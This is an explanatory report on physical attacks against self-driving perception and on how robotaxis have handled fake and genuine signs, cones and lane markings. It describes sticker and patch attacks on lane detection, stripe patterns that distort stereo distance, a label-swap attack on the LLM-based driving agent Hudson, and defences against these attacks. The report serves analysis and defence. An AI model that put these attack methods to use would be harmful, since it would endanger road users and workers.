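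Sato and colleagues also tried drawing false white lines in the same area. These succeeded in 54% of cases when the area was 36 metres long, but only 2.5% when it was 12 metres long. The Tencent stickers covered less than 5 metres, so they would probably have had little effect on a road with clear lines. Drivers should therefore expect that kind of attack mainly at junctions and other places where the markings stop.

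Three further tests each covered part of what would happen on a real road:

- **Simulated crashes.** In a driving simulator, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road, from all 18 starting positions in each case. It left its lane after about 1.0 and 1.4 seconds.
- **A printed patch.** The researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed a real OpenPilot camera in front of them. The software called for 24.5° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. It still called for at least 20° to the left under all 12 lighting conditions.
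- **A real car.** On a dead-end road, the researchers replaced the lane detector's output in a Toyota Camry with false lane positions from the simulator. At about 28 mph, the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. It hit none in ten normal runs.

The Camry test is more informative about the car's other safety features than about the patch. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector, so it could not serve as an independent check. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. The obstacles were cardboard boxes, however, and the brakes might respond differently to a real barrier or truck.

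Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole sequence, from a patch on the road to a moving car. The test with a printed patch covered part of that sequence, but the camera was mounted on a tripod, so the test could not show whether the error would persist as a car moved.

Five simple ways of filtering the camera images, including compression and blurring, did not stop the attack. Settings that kept normal driving intact left the attack working 99% to 100% of the time, and stronger settings made the car leave its lane even without a patch.

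### Tesla's reply

In a 2019 reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern", arguing that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cites experts who also considered the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their own findings, the company confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer. It again stressed the driver's duty to pay attention and mentioned no plan for a fix.

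Tesla's argument is somewhat convincing at the crossroads, where the car had to move several metres to reach the oncoming lane and an attentive driver might well have corrected it on the way. It is weaker on a highway, where the car in the calculation above crosses the line before an average driver can react. The driver is also unlikely to act early. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a sequence of views from the driver's seat as a car approached a patch. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over just before it began to affect the steering.

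A robotaxi has no driver to override it. Remote assistance cannot fill that role, because a vehicle that detects a false line with high confidence would not request help, and a remote assistant could hardly respond within two seconds. The vehicle therefore needs another way to locate its lane. Sato and colleagues suggest a stored map, or lidar, which can detect lane markings because paint and asphalt reflect laser light differently. They warn that a map can raise false alarms when the vehicle's estimate of its position is slightly off. Tencent Keen Security Lab recommends training vehicles to recognise oncoming lanes, so that they can reject any line leading into one.

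### Newer lane perception

The success rates probably do not apply to current cars. Even among three older versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, a patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. Patches worked at least 90% of the time on the version they were designed for, so an attacker who could study a newer system might still succeed.

Some newer systems use online map construction, mapping lane lines, road edges and crossings as the vehicle drives. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents what it describes as the first physical attack on this method, which uses subtle roadside interference. The attack suggests that replacing the lane detector does not remove the problem, and that an attacker might not need to touch the lane.

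End-to-end systems may not output lane lines, so an attack designed to bend those lines would have to target something else. This protection is limited. Sato and colleagues mention earlier attacks on end-to-end research models that directly targeted the final steering angle. A network that considers the whole scene might use kerbs, parked cars and oncoming traffic to reject a false line, but that would need testing in a moving vehicle.

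Tests of the lane detector alone can mislead in either direction. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four main types of lane detection and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each withstood attacks in driving. Conversely, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made software miss its targets more than 70% of the time without affecting the driving of the complete system. The older lane tests are still good evidence that persistent errors can steer a car out of its lane, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen today.

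### Stripes that distort distance

A recent result concerns how far away objects appear. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), published in September, describes errors in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two slightly different views. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

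Z = fB / d

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift in pixels. Repeated stripes make it easy to match the wrong ones. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels, *B* is 0.3 metres and the true shift is 10 pixels, so that the object is 30 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches a stripe to its neighbour, the shift becomes 15 or 5 pixels and the object appears to be 20 or 60 metres away.

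The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They also developed defences that recognise repeated patterns or change how the models respond to them, and tested the defences in simulations and on a real vehicle.

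The pattern was on a car, so the test does not show that a striped crosswalk would cause the same mistake. A robotaxi with lidar can also compare the cameras' estimate with a direct distance measurement. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the errors can occur without an attacker. The regular stripes of a fence, for example, can cause them.

### Worn lines and leftover markings

Ordinary roads cause the same problem for lane detection. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* notes that strange markings are common in construction zones. A crew may shift a lane for a few weeks, paint new lines and leave traces of the old ones. Elsewhere one line wears away while the other stays bright, or residents paint a bike lane across the old layout.

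A leftover line can lead a car out of its lane even if the steering works perfectly. Suppose the software mistakes an old line 0.6 metres inside a 2.7-metre lane for the left edge. The path midway between the detected lines then moves 0.3 metres to the right. This is slightly more than the 0.285 metres of clearance on each side shown in the table, so the car touches the right line. OpenPilot gives less weight to lines it detects with less confidence, so a faint trace would move its path less than a bright one.

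Shadows and other lighting effects also interfere with lane detection. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark for "environmental illusions", describes a training method that made lane detection only 3.76% more robust to illumination effects.

Better filtering of suspicious lines would help against stickers but could make worn roads harder to handle. Jing and colleagues propose rejecting lines that are unusually small or turn sharply. This rule would also reject some real markings, because worn paint can leave only a thin strip and a temporary lane may bend sharply around roadworks.

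## False signs and misplaced cones met by robotaxis in service

People have interfered with robotaxis on public streets using a T-shirt, a toy sign and ordinary traffic cones, which are much cruder than the stickers and patches used in attack research. The vehicles usually stopped. But Waymo's recall filings for 2026 list at least 24 occasions when its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones despite genuine signs and cones.

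### A T-shirt, a bonnet and a toy sign

In 2024, an influencer in Los Angeles stood at the roadside in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, posing as the sign. In his video, carried by the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, a Waymo stops for him. Either the red octagon at chest height or the presence of a person at the edge of the road could explain the stop. Repeating the test in a plain shirt would have helped to show which.

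Stopping may have been the right response, as it would be for a crossing guard's handheld sign. Vezess warned that a shirt showing a 90 km/h limit might make a car speed up near a school where the limit is 30. The video is weak evidence for that, because a robotaxi's stored map would normally hold the real limit.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the spread of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and didn't move until somebody removed the cone. The software may have treated the cone as a traffic control device, which would be a mistake because a cone on a bonnet doesn't close a lane. It may instead have stopped the car because the cone blocked part of the sensors' view, or because it detected an unknown object on the bonnet, which is a good reason to stay still. The protesters' videos don't show which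 explanation is right.

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep out empty Waymos. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* describes up to 50 of them entering between 6 and 7 one morning, turning round at the end and leaving. Residents had contacted Waymo and the Georgia Department of Transportation without result. They expected the vehicles' sensors to detect the sign as an obstruction, but eight Waymos entered the street and got stuck trying to turn round.

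If that account is right, the vehicles passed the toy sign on their way in, so they probably didn't obey it. They may have treated it as an obstacle on the way out, or got in each other's way at the end of a narrow street. Waymo apologised and said it had fixed the routing with its fleet partner, but it didn't explain what caused the problem. Changing the routes removed the residents' reason for putting up the sign, but it didn't show how the vehicles would respond to another one.

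### Boxed in with cones in Denver

Waymo started its Denver service on 1 September 2026, and by late November its investigators had linked one man to about 30 attacks on its vehicles. According to Attack of the Fanboy, which draws on The New York Times and The Denver Post, he stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, placed orange cones around it to trap it, and threw eggs at it. Sometimes he threw the eggs from his car. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he occasionally left the Waymo blocked in by the cones. The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, which suggests a motive. The police have not named him.

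Jeff Hunley was riding to the Union Station neighbourhood when the man attacked his Waymo. He had expected anyone who did this to be a child, and said he was "more shocked than scared". He felt safe in the car and didn't think the man had noticed he was there. Another passenger might have felt unsafe with a stranger blocking the car's way out.

Each vehicle had a stopped car ahead, cones around it and often a man on foot close by. It is unclear how much the cones helped to keep the vehicles in place. Software that somehow recognised them as fake might still have kept the vehicle stopped, because it also has to avoid hitting objects and people. A stopped car with cones around it might also look like a crash scene from the vehicle's position. A human driver could have got out and moved the cones, which a remote assistant cannot do.

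Waymo said the 30 attacks had cost it about $2,000 so far, or about $67 each, because it had to take the vehicles out of service for professional cleaning. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, gives about $800 per incident, which would total $24,000. More of the coverage uses the lower total, but the discrepancy matters because the prosecutors' first decision depended on whether there was any damage.

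Waymo asked for criminal charges over seven of the incidents. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, decided against charges and called the dispute a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." But Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, argued that the cleaning costs probably met the threshold for criminal mischief.

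After the case attracted public attention, Jablow said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a way to stop the attacks. The man had still not been charged on 3 December, when Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating.

In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors did charge a man who allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors. However, CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that the case also involved a caved-in windscreen and damage to tyres, a mirror and a sensor. Three of the four vandalism counts alleged more than $400 of damage. The Denver man stopped far more vehicles but apparently damaged none of them.

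### Closed ramps and lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In the following year its vehicles repeatedly entered parts of freeways closed for construction. The spring figures in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes a later filing.

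| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | Type of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Ramp closed by signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Ramps closed by signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Lanes closed by cones |
| 1 October to 6 November | Probably includes US 101 near Burlingame, California | 8 | Closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Not reported | 3 | Closed freeway lanes |

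In Phoenix, Waymo's vehicles did not recognise the closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so information about them presumably existed before the vehicles arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its vehicles' awareness of and response to closures.

The cause of the May entries is less certain. Seven vehicles drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception fault, but if the software detected the cones and steered between them to avoid something else, perception may have worked and the planner made the mistake. Waymo did not identify the other hazards.

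A passenger's account fits the second explanation slightly better. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area vehicles, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that he saw construction signs, lights and distant police as the vehicle sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential area. The software could have been trying to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger can't see how it ranks hazards.

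Waymo paused freeway service on 19 May. In a public statement quoted by SFist (2026), the company mentioned "recent technical learnings" but no particular incident. The recall filing of 17 June, which covered 3,871 driving systems, included the number of vehicles and the suspected causes.

Waymo's remedy was a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the vehicle when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and use remote assistance more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

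### California's freeway order

The update did not solve the problem, and Waymo counted 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. These probably include one cited by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in which three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

CBS News describes three vehicles entering one closure in the Burlingame incident, whereas Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that they entered on separate occasions. If three vehicles made the same mistake within minutes, there could be a single cause, such as an unusual gap in the cones. Failures at different times would suggest that the software has trouble with a wider range of closures.

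On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on California freeways. The order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, Associated Press (2026) reported. The DMV noted that the November incidents followed both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

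Waymo replied that its "freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel and suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes this as the company's second freeway pause since the 2025 launch, though Waymo had also restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents.

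On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributes the problem to unusual circumstances in which a vehicle may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This doesn't explain why the June update failed to prevent the behaviour. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software fix and keeping its vehicles off freeways in the meantime.

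At least 15 of the 24 entries fell on three dates. They cluster this way because many vehicles in the fleet run the same software and follow similar routes. If one vehicle misjudges a closure, the next may well do the same, and several can drive towards the same road crew. The 24 entries therefore probably represent far fewer distinct failures.

### Police directing traffic

On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them. Officers may do this so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its path.

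Patrol cars with flashing lights were in view of the robotaxi's cameras, but there may have been no sign, cone or painted line forbidding the manoeuvre. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake, although Waymo has not confirmed this. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the software detected a possible construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise open freeway might not have met that condition.

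A second recall, also filed on 19 November, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a collision on 8 May at an intersection under police control. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

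Here the vehicle obeyed the officer's genuine signal at first, but didn't keep obeying it. The collision might have been prevented if the vehicle had remembered the signal, as many production cars remember signs. But a vehicle that remembered every hand signal indefinitely could stay stopped after an officer had left. Waymo began sending out a software fix for intersections in mid-September and finished on 6 November, the day of the traffic break. Because the fix was for intersections, it may have had no effect on the freeway.

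### A market with its barricades moved

A Waymo also drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver at about 8:15 one Sunday morning in autumn 2026, while vendors were setting up. The barricades stood to one side so that vendors could unload. According to Nicole Jarman, the market's production director, the Waymo followed the vendors' traffic out. The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market*, however, describes it as dodging barricades and ignoring signs.

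The vehicle drove slowly and stopped when people were nearby, and the organisers reported no injuries or damage. Vendors tried to direct it out of the closed area, which was difficult without a driver to talk to. Waymo said it was committed to learning from the incident but did not explain the cause. It is not known whether the vehicle detected the closure signs, or whether its map included the market.

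This is weaker evidence of false rejection than the freeway entries. The street was closed to general traffic, but the barricades were open and other vehicles were driving through. A human driver who didn't know the market might also have followed a vendor's van, though a human could have asked someone for directions.

### One fleet, both errors

In autumn 2026, one man with a Corolla and some cones could trap a Waymo in Denver, while other Waymos were driving into closed lanes on California freeways. If the cones rather than the car held the Denver vehicles in place, that was false acceptance, since the vehicles obeyed cones that marked no real closure. Driving into a closed lane is false rejection, because the vehicle fails to obey a real one. A fleet can make both errors at once, so neither set of incidents shows that its software is too likely or too unlikely to obey cones overall.

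If Waymo responded to the Denver attacks by making its software give cones less weight, so that a vehicle would drive between them whenever the road beyond looked clear, attackers would need a better barrier. But seven Waymos had already driven between cones into a construction zone in May, and this change would make such entries more likely. Giving cones more weight would keep more vehicles out of closed lanes, but it would also make it easier to stop a robotaxi by putting a cone in front of it.

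The Denver attacks cost money and delayed passengers, but a vehicle entering a freeway construction zone at speed could kill a worker. If Waymo had to choose, it should therefore accept more false stops to keep its vehicles out of work zones. This argument is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be in a freeway lane with moving traffic, or where a trapped passenger is at risk from an attacker.

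The trade-off may also be less strict than it appears. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the same part of the software handled the cones in Denver and on US 101. Waymo's explanation of what happened in May raises the possibility that the freeway software recognised the cones but gave another hazard higher priority. If so, Waymo could correct that priority without changing how its vehicles respond to cones on city streets.

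The surroundings differed as well. In Denver, a man took cones from the boot of his car and put them around a vehicle with cameras on every side. On the freeway, the cones marked a closure where road crews were working. Software that took account of who placed a cone and what was happening around it might make fewer errors of both kinds.

### Missing numbers

The public record is a poor guide to how often either error happens. The T-shirt and the bonnet cones became known through videos made to amuse or protest, and few people would film or share a Waymo waiting correctly behind genuine cones. The best information about causes comes from Waymo, which owns the vehicles and has an interest in how the public judges them. Its recall filings are more detailed than its press statements, but even the May filing leaves two possible causes open.

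The number of encounters that the vehicles handled well is also missing. According to Stumpf, Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to roughly one every 2 million miles, but most of those miles were probably on roads without closed lanes. The fleet entered about one in 90 closed freeway lanes if it came across 1,000 of them in that time, or about one in 9,000 if it came across 100,000. Either rate would be easier to judge beside a figure for human drivers, who also enter closed lanes by mistake.

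Crash statistics leave out incidents with signs or cones that don't cause a collision. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That comparison would not include the closed-lane entries reported in autumn, none of which caused a collision, or a robotaxi stuck behind cones in Denver.

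## Telling a changed sign from a genuine one

Most defences researchers have tested against altered signs look for misreadings, such as those that stickers cause. They don't help with the neighbour's stop sign, because the camera reads it correctly.

### Agreement between images

As a vehicle approaches a sign, software can check whether the sign's classification stays the same across camera images taken from different distances and angles. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes Hudson, a system that passes perception data to a language model. In one case study, the model received seven frames. The first three contained a stop sign, and the vehicle began to slow. From the fourth frame on, an attacker changed the label to a speed limit. Conventional software would have accepted the new label and driven on, but Hudson treated the sudden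 change as implausible and prepared to stop.

This attack was fairly easy to notice because it began partway through the approach, as a light attack might. Stickers are on the sign from the start, and the best of the 2017 stickers worked from every position, so the readings from successive images would have matched. The check can also reject a genuine sign, since an electronic speed limit sign may change as a car drives towards it. The car also keeps moving while it waits for more images, covering about 8 metres in half a second at 35 mph.

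*AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise when images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive time steps, are inconsistent. This should help against a beam of light aimed at one lens, but a printed sticker looks the same to every camera that can see the sign.

Another check, PercepGuard, compares an object's label with how its outline moves through successive images. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made software classify cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781 out of a perfect 1. It would probably do worse on signs, because a stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still, while cars and pedestrians move differently.

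Software can also run two models on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired a detector that draws boxes around objects with a segmentation model that traces their outlines. An attack designed for one model often affects the other differently. Their consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (D + S)

where *D* and *S* are the numbers of objects that the two models find, and *M* is the number on which they agree about both position and label. A low score suggests that somebody has altered the image.

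Chen and colleagues tried 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images, adding digital noise across the whole picture. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the check ranks an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one. Every pair scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

A single altered sign is harder to catch with this score. If both models find the same 20 objects and disagree only about the label on one sign, *C* is still 0.95. Catching that disagreement would require a cut-off above 0.95, and Chen and colleagues warn that even 0.75 would produce false alarms. On a busy street, it would therefore be safer to compare the models sign by sign. The method is not limited to digital noise, since they report that the system detected a physical patch attack on traffic signs in real time. However, the attacks in the main test targeted one model at a time,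 and an attacker who optimised a pattern against both might get them to agree on the wrong answer.

### Covering part of the sign

PatchCleanser, an earlier defence, hides parts of an image and checks whether the classification changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German signs using 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any small patch.

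The software classifies the image under each mask. If the answers differ, it adds a second mask to the masked images that received a minority answer. An answer that comes from the patch should change once the second mask covers the patch, while a correct answer should stay the same under every second mask. If the classifier labels a clean sign correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs, no patch of the permitted size can change the final result. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this guarantee holds.

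A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. An ordinary classifier identified only 4.8% of masked signs correctly. Saxena and colleagues raised this to 60.0% by training the classifier on masked signs. On signs with adversarial patches, the new training raised the defended system's accuracy from 74.6% to 85.7%.

The protection reduces accuracy on genuine signs. The undefended classifier misread 0.8% of clean signs, while the improved system misread 6.3%. The improved system also needs at least 36 classifications per image and sometimes hundreds, so with a camera taking 20 images a second, it would have to perform between 720 and about 13,000 classifications a second for one sign.

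The guarantee covers one square patch filling 2.4% of the image, whereas the 2017 attack used several stickers. The researchers used only digital patches, which they designed against the undefended classifier. A vehicle can't tell whether the sign in front of it belongs to the certified 60%, because checking requires a clean image and the correct label.

A related approach raises an alarm whenever the masked copies get different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) illustrates this approach's weakness with a genuine 50 km/h sign. Some masked copies of that sign are classified as 100 km/h, so the defence cannot guarantee that it will detect every harmful alteration of it. In the example, the masked copies of an altered version all get the same label, so the defence raises no alarm.

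Ma and colleagues tested their own machine-readable patterns against detectors that look for suspicious patches. NutNet partly stopped the attack, but the sign recognition software then detected only 4% of genuine signs. A vehicle running it would have avoided an occasional false acceptance by rejecting genuine signs almost constantly. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but gave the weakest protection.

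### Shape, position and setting

Lidar can expose a stop sign projected onto a wall, and often one printed on a billboard, but not stickers on a real sign. At long range, only a few laser pulses may hit a thin plate, so a vehicle that required lidar confirmation might accept genuine signs too late. Radar helps less because it can detect a metal plate without resolving its shape well enough to distinguish a stop sign from an advertisement.

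The height, size and orientation checks in Waymo's patent would catch a sign on a T-shirt or a toy sign. They take little computing time, but genuine signs do not always meet the standard. For *CueCAn*, Gupta, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) recorded about 10,000 sign sequences on Asian roads, and their labels include tilt, damage and non-standard colours and shapes. A strict rule would reject some of those genuine signs.

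Software can also check whether a sign fits its location. Fraunhofer's *Future Mobility* gives the example of a stop sign on a highway just after a 120 km/h limit, where the sign is probably wrong and braking would be unwise. An 80 km/h limit beside a school is also suspicious. Hudson made a similar judgement and kept its speed when an attacker changed the label of the car ahead to a stop sign.

A stop sign at a street corner fits its surroundings, so this check would not help with the neighbour's sign. The check can also make a vehicle doubt genuine warnings. Cones across a freeway lane are unusual, yet the ones that Waymo's vehicles drove past in 2026 marked real construction zones. A vehicle should therefore treat a poor fit as a reason to look for more evidence rather than as proof that a sign is false.

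### The stored map

Checking the road against the stored map is less reliable than it sounds. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real map changes, recorded by autonomous vehicles in six North American cities. Its 1,043 recordings average 54 seconds, and more than 200 of them contain real changes to lanes or crosswalks.

Lambert and Hays trained models to decide whether a camera image still matched the map. Because real changes are rare, they made training examples by editing accurate maps, for instance deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane. Their best model scored 84% on invented changes but only 73% on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. It recognised 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones. They concluded that such models were not yet accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

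A 26% false alarm rate is a serious problem when changes are so rare. Lambert and Hays divided the cities into squares 30 metres wide and found that a vehicle came across a changed lane or crosswalk about once in every 18,124 squares it entered, or roughly every 540 km. If the model made one judgement per square, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for each real change. Combining many images would reduce that number, but probably not enough for a vehicle to act on every alarm.

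The rate of change also varies between cities. Over five months, about 7 in every 1,000 regularly visited squares changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto. These figures leave out signs and temporary changes such as cones, which Lambert and Hays thought onboard object recognition should handle.

Other methods compare individual features. *HD Map Verification Without Accurate Localization Prior Using Spatio-Semantic 1D Signals* reports detecting between 49% and 98% of changed features, with false alarm rates usually below 15%. The method needs only a rough estimate of the vehicle's position, and the vehicle can keep using unchanged features. *RTMap* (2025) detects changes while building and correcting the map as vehicles repeatedly drive the same road.

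When the map and the camera disagree about a sign, the vehicle has to weigh both, and how much weight each gets depends on whether a sign has appeared or disappeared. Always following the map would make the vehicle ignore new signs and closures, but the map gives no protection against stickers that hide a sign if the vehicle always follows the camera.

### Signs that disappear

The software can examine the size, position and face of a sign that somebody has added. But when somebody removes a sign, the detector outputs nothing, just as it does when a truck blocks the view or the camera misses the sign.

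*Diff-Net* (2021) addresses this problem for traffic signals. The usual method detects the signals in an image and compares them with the map. Diff-Net draws the mapped signals as a second image and trains a network to compare the two images, so the network can learn what a missing signal looks like. On 44 real video clips, it correctly identified whether a signal had been added, removed or left unchanged 81% of the time, compared with 56% for the usual method.

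A single failure to detect a mapped sign is weak evidence that the sign is gone. In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) give 10% as a typical rate at which front cameras miss signs. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 signs on the map is no longer there. If the camera detects nothing at a mapped sign, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the sign is in place. If three vehicles detected nothing on separate trips, the odds would be roughly even, but only if their misses were independent, which they would not be if a branch or a bag hid the sign from all three.

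Lidar helps separate these cases. Lambert and Hays used its depth measurements to exclude mapped features hidden behind something closer to the vehicle. Lidar might also detect a bagged sign as an object on a post, which would show that nobody had removed the sign, but not whether a road crew or a prankster had covered it.

Matching errors can also hide a sign's removal. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) correctly identified four removed signs and six that remained, but the test was too small to give a reliable rate. It allowed a detected sign to be up to 20 metres from its mapped position. At a small intersection, a stop sign on the opposite corner could fall within that distance and be mistaken for the missing one.

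Where there is no map, software can look for features that usually come with a sign, such as a speed bump or a side road. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,000 video clips in which the feature was visible but the sign was absent. Their best classifier recognised images containing such features with 98% precision (the share of images it flagged that did contain one) and 93% recall (the share of images containing one that it flagged). These figures measure only how well it found the features, and a feature doesn't prove that a sign is missing, since many corners have never had a stop sign.

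### Other vehicles and other drivers

Vehicles can pool what they detect. In the system that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated, a report of a change prompts a server to request data from every participating vehicle that enters the area, until the new map is good enough. The simulation covered 1.2 km of urban road with 33 signs. The F1 score rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, and the researchers concluded that around 30 journeys were enough. A busy road might provide those in an hour, but a quiet corner that two participating vehicles pass each day would take more than two weeks.

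The simulated cameras made random errors, which averaging removes. But an adversarial alteration can cause the same error in every car that runs the same software, and more reports from those cars would then only make the wrong answer look better supported. Reports from several makes of car would be more useful, since the stickers that fooled one production car failed on the other three.

Fleet reports can also put false signs on the map. *High Precision Map Conflation of Fleet Sourced Traffic Signs* (Kango, Eraqi and Moustafa) describes an Amazon system that adds new signs to a map from vehicle cameras. It could add about 51% of stop signs automatically with roughly 99% precision, leaving the others for human review. A sign counts as correct if its type, position and direction are right. The neighbour's stop sign would meet that standard, and once it was on the map, vehicles would treat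 it as an established sign.

An attacker could also send false reports. *GCP* (2025) tries to identify a vehicle that sends them by comparing its detections with those of other vehicles and by checking whether objects move plausibly over time. *GCP* models an attack that concentrates false data in areas the receiving vehicle cannot see, where it depends most on other vehicles.

A vehicle can also compare its reading of a sign with how human drivers behave. If stickers make software read a stop sign as a speed limit, people will still stop, so several cars stopping at the same line is evidence that the vehicle may have misread the sign. This check is easy to make, but it needs other traffic. It also fails with false signs, because drivers obey those too, and it can mislead at a new sign that drivers who regularly use the road have not yet noticed.

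Over longer periods, traffic data can reveal missing signs. In *Map Attribute Validation using Historic Floating Car Data and Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Esselborn, Misera and colleagues used past vehicle speeds to find yield signs that were on a map of Germany but no longer on the road. If cars pass a mapped yield sign without slowing as they do at others, the sign may be gone. About 90% of the signs the method flagged were missing, but it found only an estimated 45% of all missing signs. Because it relies on stored data, it can correct the map but cannot alert a vehicle to a change made that morning. Esselborn and colleagues expected cameras to handle newly added signs better.

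### A road authority's digital record

A vehicle needs a record of what the road authority has approved to tell the neighbour's stop sign from an identical official one. *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus*, a patent document, describes a vehicle that classifies a sign, retrieves the reference description for that location from a remote service, and compares the two. If stickers made a stop sign look like a speed limit, the service would return "stop". If the neighbour had put the sign up, it should return no sign.

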